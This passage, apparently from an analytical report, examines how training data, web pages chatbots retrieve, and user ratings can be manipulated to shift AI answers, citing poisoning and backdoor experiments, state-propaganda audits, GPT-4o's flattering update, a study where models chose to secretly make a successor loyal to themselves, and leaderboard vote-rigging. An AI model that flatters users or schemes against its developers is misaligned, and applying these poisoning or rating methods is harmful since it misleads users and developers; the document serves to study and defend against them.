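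The formula *A* = *V*(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*) gives a rough idea of the scale. Suppose existing documents divide evenly on each of two hypothetical subjects, an obscure one with 400 documents in the training data and a famous one with 4 million.

| Target share for one side | Documents to add, obscure subject | Documents to add, famous subject |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 1 million |
| 75% | 400 | 4 million |
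| 90% | 1,600 | 16 million |

These are only the documents that survive filtering. If they were blog comments and 4 percent of them survived, reaching 60 percent would take about 2,500 comments on the obscure subject and 25 million on the famous one. A single patient operator could post 2,500 comments, but 25 million is more than the FCC received in total.

Real subjects also vary this much in how often they appear. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up most often, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

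The formula counts competing documents, but a model's answer also depends on how consistently the documents are worded, when the model sees them and what later training teaches it. Experiments are needed to measure how closely its answers follow the count.

Graf and colleagues ran such an experiment with three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They planted text favoring one company in each pair, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favored company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They repeated the check after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to follow requests. The results for the largest model are below.

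| Planted share of tokens | Prefers favored company before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted text clearly worked before tuning, though increasing it tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, added almost nothing. Tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. The largest model showed no remaining effect from the version most like an ordinary comment, which had no labels marking question and answer. The test used three pairs of names with 20 questions for each, so the two or three points left in the table could easily be noise.

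At the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Those documents reliably made models produce gibberish after a trigger, while the 520,000 tokens shifted a preference by 11 points, and by about two after tuning. The models and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that competing text accounts for the different results.

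Zhang and colleagues produced a more lasting shift, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. Their planted text totaled 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if they divided it evenly. That is probably far more than the rest of the dataset contained on whether HP or Epson makes better printers, so for most of these comparisons there was little other text to counteract it. Like Graf and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so neither test shows what a chatbot would write if someone asked it which product to buy.

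In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more harmful content but scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Planting vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to the researchers, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That increase took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

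The five dollars covers only writing the articles. The researchers placed them in the dataset themselves, and getting them through a crawler and its filters would cost more. The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm, based on the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Few political subjects have a comparable database to check against.

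The largest shift came from training on real propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The effect persisted after the model was trained in English to act as an assistant.

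General Chinese web text and unscripted news from state-controlled outlets pushed the answers in the same direction, but less than the government-scripted articles did. The difference between scripted and unscripted news suggests that the uniform wording of the scripted articles adds to their effect.

Two features of the design made the model easier to influence. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the articles had little to compete with, and they were added in one concentrated block after the rest of pretraining. Someone who posts text on the web can choose a language or subject with little competing text, but can't choose when in training a model will receive it.

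### When the text is about AI

Some of what people post online is about AI, and a model trained on that text may learn to behave as it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current model's goals.

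The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action, such as the secretly loyal successor, in 45 percent of scenarios. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered this to 31 percent. Adding stories and articles in which AI systems behave badly raised it to 51 percent, and adding stories and articles in which they behave well lowered it to 9 percent. On a second set of scenarios, which the added documents did not cover, the good examples cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad ones made no difference.

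Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning more about bad behavior early may make it easier for later training to suppress. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could last.

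These results are mildly reassuring about sabotage. The added documents came to over 5 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the data and some 12,000 times as much text as the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. Even in that quantity, bad examples changed the model less than good ones did. Unlike a developer, an outsider can't add material in bulk or at the stage of training where it works best. But the drop from 45 to 31 percent suggests that people who argue online about dangerous AI already influence models without meaning to. The tests were multiple-choice questions for fairly small models, with one training run per condition, so they may not predict what a leading model does when it acts on its own.

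### Evidence from models in use

None of these experiments shows that someone deliberately changed a company's released chatbot by planting text in its pretraining data. The closest evidence is about Chinese state media and comes from the rest of the study by Waight and colleagues.

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset built largely from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with such articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most came from other sites that repeated the text, so a developer who blocked the official sites would have missed them.

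The training data of commercial models evidently included the same material. Given the first ten words of a phrase typical of state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it 3 to 10 percent of the time. They also answered political questions about China differently depending on the language. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same question, they found the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the split was about even.

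A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its government in that language relative to English. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the main findings hold for current models, which complete the state-media phrases far more often than the older models did.

The evidence is weakest for commercial models, because outsiders can't retrain them without the state media. People who write in Chinese may praise the government more often for their own reasons, and a model would learn that too. Censorship also raises the favorable share of the text, since deleting critical documents has the same effect as adding favorable ones. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single part of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of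 it. That seems right, because the experiment with Llama 2 fits the pattern in commercial models well.

Even so, this differs from poisoning because governments wrote the articles for people to read. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

The pro-Russian Pravda network looks more deliberate. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach readers. The articles cover many subjects, but if all of them had survived filtering, concerned the invented famous subject and taken the same side, that side's share would have risen from 50 to 74 percent. The developers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data as a precaution. This shows that they took the threat seriously, but not that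 the network had changed any model's weights. The network's pages can also reach users through chatbots that look them up.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless triggers at several rates in a large training run and check at the end which ones still work. This would measure how well backdoors survive at full scale, where outsiders can't afford to experiment. An opinion would be harder to test this way, because the developer would have to give its own model a bias that any user might encounter.

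## Planted text in the web pages that chatbots look up

Most chatbots now search the web while they answer, so a planted page can reach their users without ever entering a training dataset.

### From a question to an answer with links

When someone asks a chatbot about the bus lane, the model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system fetches a few of them, often keeping only the passages that best match the question. The model then writes an answer from these passages and adds links to its sources.

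To influence the answer, a planted page has to be in the search engine's index, rank high enough for the system to select it, and contain a passage that seems to answer the question. Once the page is planted, the operator only has to wait for the search engine to find it.

That wait can be very short. On October 20, 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for inventing whistleblowers. The next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overview summary above Google's search results all repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it.

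A few planted texts can be enough to change a chatbot's answer. *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, by dadaam, summarizes an older laboratory experiment in which researchers added five malicious texts to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. The clean texts gave little protection because a retrieval system reads only the few texts that best match the question. In the formula for shifting a count, *V* is therefore the number of genuine pages the model reads, however many exist. If the model reads five pages and only two genuine ones address the question, three planted pages make up 60 percent of the evidence.

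The experimenters could put their texts directly into the collection. On the open web, a new page has to outrank other pages, which is hard on a subject that major newspapers cover. An operator can avoid some of that competition by adding a comment to a forum thread that already ranks well. The system may then fetch the comment whenever a question leads it to that thread.

### Data voids and LLM grooming

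A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever has been planted. Researchers first used the term for ordinary search engines. Some voids concern obscure places or people, and others last only for the first hours of a news story. Anyone who invents an event, such as the capture of a village, also creates a void, because no newspaper will have reported that it didn't happen.

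Large language model (LLM) grooming means publishing pages so that AI systems will pick them up, during training or through search. The term implies intent, which is hard to establish from the pages alone because a page written for people can have the same effect on a chatbot. Businesses openly do something similar called generative engine optimization, arranging web content so that chatbots retrieve and cite it. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that sell this service.

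### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, which the French government agency Viginum exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Its sites look like local news outlets but mostly translate and republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. Technical evidence links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, more than twenty of the sites ran the same unsupported story that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister on a call that the front was collapsing.

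Re: Russia counts 182 domains and subdomains, about 70 of them aimed at European countries in their own languages, and 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z cites about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The counts differ, perhaps because the researchers tracked different sets of sites.

Few people seem to read the Pravda network's articles. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network probably existed to influence AI systems. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes how the network's articles have since turned up in Common Crawl. Links from Wikipedia also lend the network some credibility. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to its sites on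 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. For their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions in English, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5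 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site.

Those links all came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than questions about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when they can find no better source.

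Their figures also show that linking to Pravda and supporting a false claim are largely separate problems. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda links.

This is good evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots generally tell people about the war, though 13 questions asked on a single day can't settle the matter. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting. Data voids and grooming can occur together, since grooming should work best on subjects where there is a void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, while Pravda translates everything. But an operator who publishes 10,000 articles a day doesn't need to pick niche subjects, because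 some of the articles will be about subjects that nobody else covers.

### Latvia's election in three languages

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, is the largest audit so far. It collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews to 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English, over ten weeks spanning Latvia's parliamentary election on October 3. The questions covered parties and candidates, voting procedures, history, security and minority rights. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), by the Estonian propaganda-tracking blog Propastop, gives the breakdown for a narrower definition of a hostile source.

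| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Answers in Russian cited hostile sources more often than those in Latvian for 52 of the 54 questions, so a few provocative questions can't explain the gap. The language of a query largely determines which pages match it, and, as *TildeOpen LLM* points out, most Russian-language web content comes from within Russia, where the legal environment shapes it. In a parallel study of Sweden's election, hostile state-linked sources appeared in 20.9 percent of answers in Russian but in less than 1 percent of those in Arabic or Somali, so asking in a minority language does not by itself make chatbots cite such sources more often.

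The assistants also differed widely in how often they cited hostile sources. Gemini did so in 57.5 percent of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4 percent, Google's AI Overviews in 20 percent and OpenAI's search in 16.8 percent. All four had the same questions and the same web available, so much of the difference must come from how each company searches for and selects sources. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, possibly because of a change in its search or filters.

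The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile citations, far less than openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik. The most cited outlet was bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Such judgments greatly affect the headline figure, which falls by about half for Russian answers when only state-owned sources count.

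The chatbots answered most checkable questions accurately. Claude, for instance, cited Russia's Central Election Commission for a description of Latvia's voting system that Latvian officials also publish. Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the share reached 80 percent. A selective choice of sources can slant the answer to such a question even if every statement in it is true.

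### Questions chosen to find gaps

The nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned a test of the opposite situation, in which Kremlin-aligned sites promote a claim and mainstream outlets hardly cover it. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two models about such claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent of its 128.

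One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. In one run, Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Both answers count as repeating the claim. Over eight runs, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a capture to presenting it as fact, so an audit with only one run could have classified Mistral as either repeating the claim or not.

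*GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and tested five models on them in English, French and German. Miller gives the total as 3,000 responses.

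*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 percent of the responses were classified as serving the operation's purpose, either by endorsing its claims or by treating them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and about 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim. The responses cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on a group of sites that made one source look like many. These sites mislead a retrieval system much as Sybil accounts mislead someone counting comments.

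Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that the questions were leading and that the researchers did not check whether the models had retrieved the claims or remembered them from training. The links make it unlikely that the models relied on memory alone, but only a comparison with the pages removed could show how much the pages contributed. On 98 percent of the audited pages, a setting lets search engines show excerpts of any length. The Demos team treated this setting as a strong sign that the operators were targeting AI, but it is weak evidence because a standard WordPress plugin adds it automatically. Nilsson-Julien's article about the study has the same setting.

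Some of the models were also small or old. OpenAI told Euronews that its model in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

### Why the rates range from 1 to 71 percent

These audits used different kinds of questions. An audit that asks only about claims found on propaganda sites measures how a model handles those claims, but not how often ordinary users get them in answers. The wording of the questions also affects the results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2025 that almost one-fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. The rate was slightly over 10 percent for neutral questions and roughly 25 percent for "malicious" ones, according to Odessa Journal. Some of that difference may come from the search engine matching the user's slanted wording.

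The same answers can produce different results depending on what is counted. In the GDI test, Mistral repeated the claim in 71 percent of its answers and presented it as true in 48 percent of those, or 34 percent of all its answers. By the same calculation, Claude presented it as true in 20 percent of all its answers. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 8 percent of answers linked to Pravda, but only 1 percent did so in support of a false claim.

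A chatbot can therefore cite a source without endorsing it. It can link to a Pravda page to debunk it, and a reader may need that link to check the debunking. But a citation can also make a site seem credible when the chatbot doesn't explain who runs it. In the Latvian study, only 5.4 percent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified the outlets as such. Counting links can also miss part of the influence, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, and GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

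Few audits compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions in English, based on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at roughly the same rate as search engines listed them, which suggests that much of the problem predates chatbots.

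### Deliberate planting or ordinary source selection

The Latvian results favor ordinary source selection as the explanation. If operators had planted pages to influence voters through AI, citations of hostile sources should have increased as the election approached, but they did not. Covert sites should also have made up more than 1 percent of those citations. The data-void explanation doesn't fit well either, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Reliable pages existed, but the assistants also used state-linked ones, far more often when the question was in Russian.

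There is some direct evidence that people are trying to influence AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that leaked Russian documents describe a plan to build "an alternative information ecosystem" that would shape the information AI systems later have about the war. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites documents obtained by Bloomberg that describe 200,000 German web pages designed to reach AI systems. Such documents are better evidence that people intend to influence AI than that they have succeeded.

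The false claims about Talarico and Volnoye did change chatbots' answers. Both came from Russian sources, so a chatbot that repeated them must have got them, directly or indirectly, from those sources. But the claims may not have been meant for chatbots, since Russia's defense ministry publicly claimed the capture of Volnoye and Storm-1516 may have been aiming only at people on X. So a falsehood can pass from a propaganda source into a chatbot's answer within a day even if nobody designed it for AI. The audits offer much less evidence that pages written for AI have had a large effect of their own.

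### Labels, exclusion lists and declining to answer

A source label next to a claim shows users that a government owns or controls the outlet. It keeps the information available and would address the 5.4 percent problem directly. TASS, Russia's state news agency, is easy to label because its ownership is public, but to label bb.lv, an AI company would have to judge whether a privately run outlet follows a government's line, and the outlet could reasonably dispute that. Labels also have to be where people will see them. When NPR asked about a fake story attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*, Meta AI's answer presented it as a real report and included caveats only in the sixth paragraph.

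An exclusion list stops the system from retrieving named sites. In GDI's trial with Claude, listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. However, Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. Reliably testing a difference that small would take around 450 answers per condition, so the list may have helped, done nothing or made matters slightly worse. Claude may also have found the claims on sites that weren't on the list.

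Operators can evade a blocklist by registering new addresses. Aksyonova describes how Pravda sites republish articles from RT, a Russian state broadcaster blocked in the EU, at addresses that search engines have not yet blocked. A blocklist also removes material that can expose a falsehood. Claude had read the state media reports that Volnoye had been captured, so it could warn that only state media had reported it. If those pages had been excluded, Claude might have found nothing and been unable to explain where the rumor came from.

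Companies can enforce such restrictions if they choose to. When Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik in June and August 2026, Meta AI refused, while ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The case for blocking is stronger when a state outlet appears unlabeled in an answer about pensions or schools, because a user who asks for RT's headlines at least knows their source.

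A system can also decline to answer when it finds too few reliable sources. Microsoft's Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent the company. But true local news often has as few sources as an invented story. If only one small newspaper covers the bus lane, a rule that requires three independent outlets would stop the chatbot from answering, even if the newspaper is right. The harm from declining also depends on what the user does next. Withholding a poor AI summary leaves the ordinary search results, which did better than the summaries in NPR's test. But when a chatbot sends people to a search engine, the results they find may be worse than the chatbot's own answer.

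A less drastic option is to answer and state how thin the evidence is, as Claude did about Volnoye. This works only if the system counts independent sources instead of pages. More than twenty Pravda sites carried the story about the Belgian prime minister, but together they were one source. Comparing the text of pages would catch only straightforward copies.

Reliable publishers can also fill a void. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organizations to do this in advance. Even one good article can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only rebuttal was in Turkish, which a chatbot found and explained in English. But an operator can invent another story in seconds, much faster than a journalist can establish that something never happened.

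## False ratings, votes and survey answers

Besides collecting text, AI developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer. These ratings affect the model more directly than a planted comment or web page does, because developers train it to produce answers that people will rate highly. Ratings are also scarce, so a few false ones can make up a large share of the total.

### From a rating to a change in behavior

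The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People rate only an initial set of answers, so the reward model extends any bias in their ratings to answers that nobody has rated.

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

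1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The gap between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an opponent and a supporter of the bus lane compare a hostile answer about it with a friendly one. The opponent submits nine ratings and the supporter submits one. The odds are nine to one, so the reward model learns a gap of about 2.2 in favor of the hostile answer. With one rating per person, the gap would be zero.

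Training can then magnify the gap. Developers usually add a penalty of strength *β* for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by *e*^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*). If the original model gave both answers equally often and *β* is 0.1, a 51 percent majority among the ratings makes the trained model give the preferred answer 60 percent of the time, a 55 percent majority 88 percent of the time, and a 60 percent majority 98 percent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal and mixes in other goals. Still, an operator who wants one-sided behavior may need only a modest majority of the ratings, which requires far fewer false ratings than near-unanimity would.

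### How many users rate answers

The most detailed public figures on user ratings come from older or smaller systems. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of Meta's public chatbot gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 7 percent of its replies. In a larger set of conversations with a public chatbot, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found that 31 percent of users had ever left a rating and that they had rated about 5 percent of replies. Ratings were much rarer in an assistant for software developers, where *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted about 200, covering 0.6 percent of turns and 2 percent of conversations. The figures imply around 350 users, who left less than one rating each on average.

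None of these sources includes a Gini index for ratings or the share of ratings from the most active raters. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not appear to publish these figures or the share of users who ever rate an answer. Ratings are probably about as unequal as posts and comments, since most users in the 2023 data rated nothing, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' figures.

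When few users rate replies, it takes fewer false ratings to shift the result. If users send a chatbot a million messages about a subject and rate 0.6 percent of the replies, the developer has 6,000 ratings. If those ratings are evenly split, adding 1,500 false ones to one side raises its share to 60 percent (4,500 of 7,500).

The people who rate may also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed rated conversations with Claude, notes that people choose whether to rate and may do so mainly when an answer is unusually helpful or unusually bad. Ratings don't always match other people's judgment either. Crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, agreed with only 70 percent of the likes and 79 percent of the dislikes in the *BlenderBot 3* data.

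Developers can get more feedback by inferring satisfaction from what users write next, such as a complaint or a rephrased question. This includes people who never click the rating buttons. However, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on such feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Inferring satisfaction this way also would not keep out AI agents, since an agent can write "thanks, that's perfect" as easily as it can click a button.

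### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering

Ratings can mislead a developer even when every rater is honest. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial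 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the main signal but two points higher on the ratings. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind (−0.8 + 0.4). If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer ends up 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favor it, even though no user has changed their mind and no rating is false.

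Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The standard tests had good results, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used for training, so it was poorly suited to catching a problem with those ratings. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

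After the release, the company monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

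This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to a change in a widely used model. But OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, says the ratings "likely" amplified the problem, and has not published a comparison with the same update without the ratings. It also has not said how the ratings were divided among users, so it is unclear whether people in general preferred flattery or just the most frequent raters.

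### Ratings planted on purpose

Research on whether someone could cause such a change deliberately began with paid raters. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. They altered part of a public dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers, marking the more harmful answer as preferred in conversations containing the secret word.

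Altering 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the secret word present, it scored the safer answer higher in 44 percent of cases, down from 75 percent. Without the word it worked normally, as with other backdoors. Transferring the effect to the finished chatbot was harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the rater had to mislabel around 5 percent of the data, or more than 2,000 comparisons. One reason is that the reward model scored all the answers in the last stage of training, so the rater could no longer label any.

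A secret word is of little use to someone who wants to change what a chatbot tells everybody. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested an attack that comes closer to that goal. The experimenters added a few false preferences to the training data, along with example answers that matched them, to make models mention a chosen name in a favorable or unfavorable light. The attack succeeded over 95 percent of the time in many of the experiments. However, the attacker had to control the text of the answers as well as the ratings, which an ordinary user can't do.

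*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack by an ordinary user who could only type prompts and rate replies. The user asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. The researchers mixed 200 such examples into 2,000 ratings and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

One of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in up to 65 percent, even though the questions no longer contained the attacker's instructions. For false financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ratings led the model to choose the falsehood 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without them. The number of planted examples mattered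 more than their share of the total.

The explanation is probably the same as for planted documents with a rare trigger. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, so almost nothing in the data contradicted the attacker. A single user therefore has a better chance of changing answers about obscure subjects than about political questions that many people rate.

The effect was also much weaker when the model answered freely. When asked what a wag was, it usually went back to saying that no such animal existed. In a preliminary test, the false claim appeared in only 16 percent of answers, even though the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings. Computer code was an exception, as the model wrote an insecure version of a program in 60 percent of its answers after 200 planted examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how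 to do than to make it accept a new fact. If so, ratings are better suited to changing tone or emphasis than to planting falsehoods, which fits what happened with GPT-4o.

Commercial developers may filter ratings or limit how many they take from each account, but the experiment included neither safeguard. There is no publicly confirmed case of someone changing a released chatbot by planting false ratings.

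### Rigging a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It combines the votes into a ranking, again with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank helps companies attract customers and investors. The votes can also affect the models, because Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

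The top of such a ranking can depend on very few people. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of a set of Chatbot Arena data, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, that version had lost to a much weaker model. Upsets count heavily because a vote moves the scores in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a strong model is predicted to win 95 percent of the time, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win (0.95 against 0.05). The two leading versions must also have been almost tied, so their order was close to random even without manipulation.

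An attacker has to work out which models wrote the answers before casting a useful false vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers to recognize a chosen model by its vocabulary, and most were right more than 95 percent of the time. In a simulated attack on past votes, moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, while raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127.

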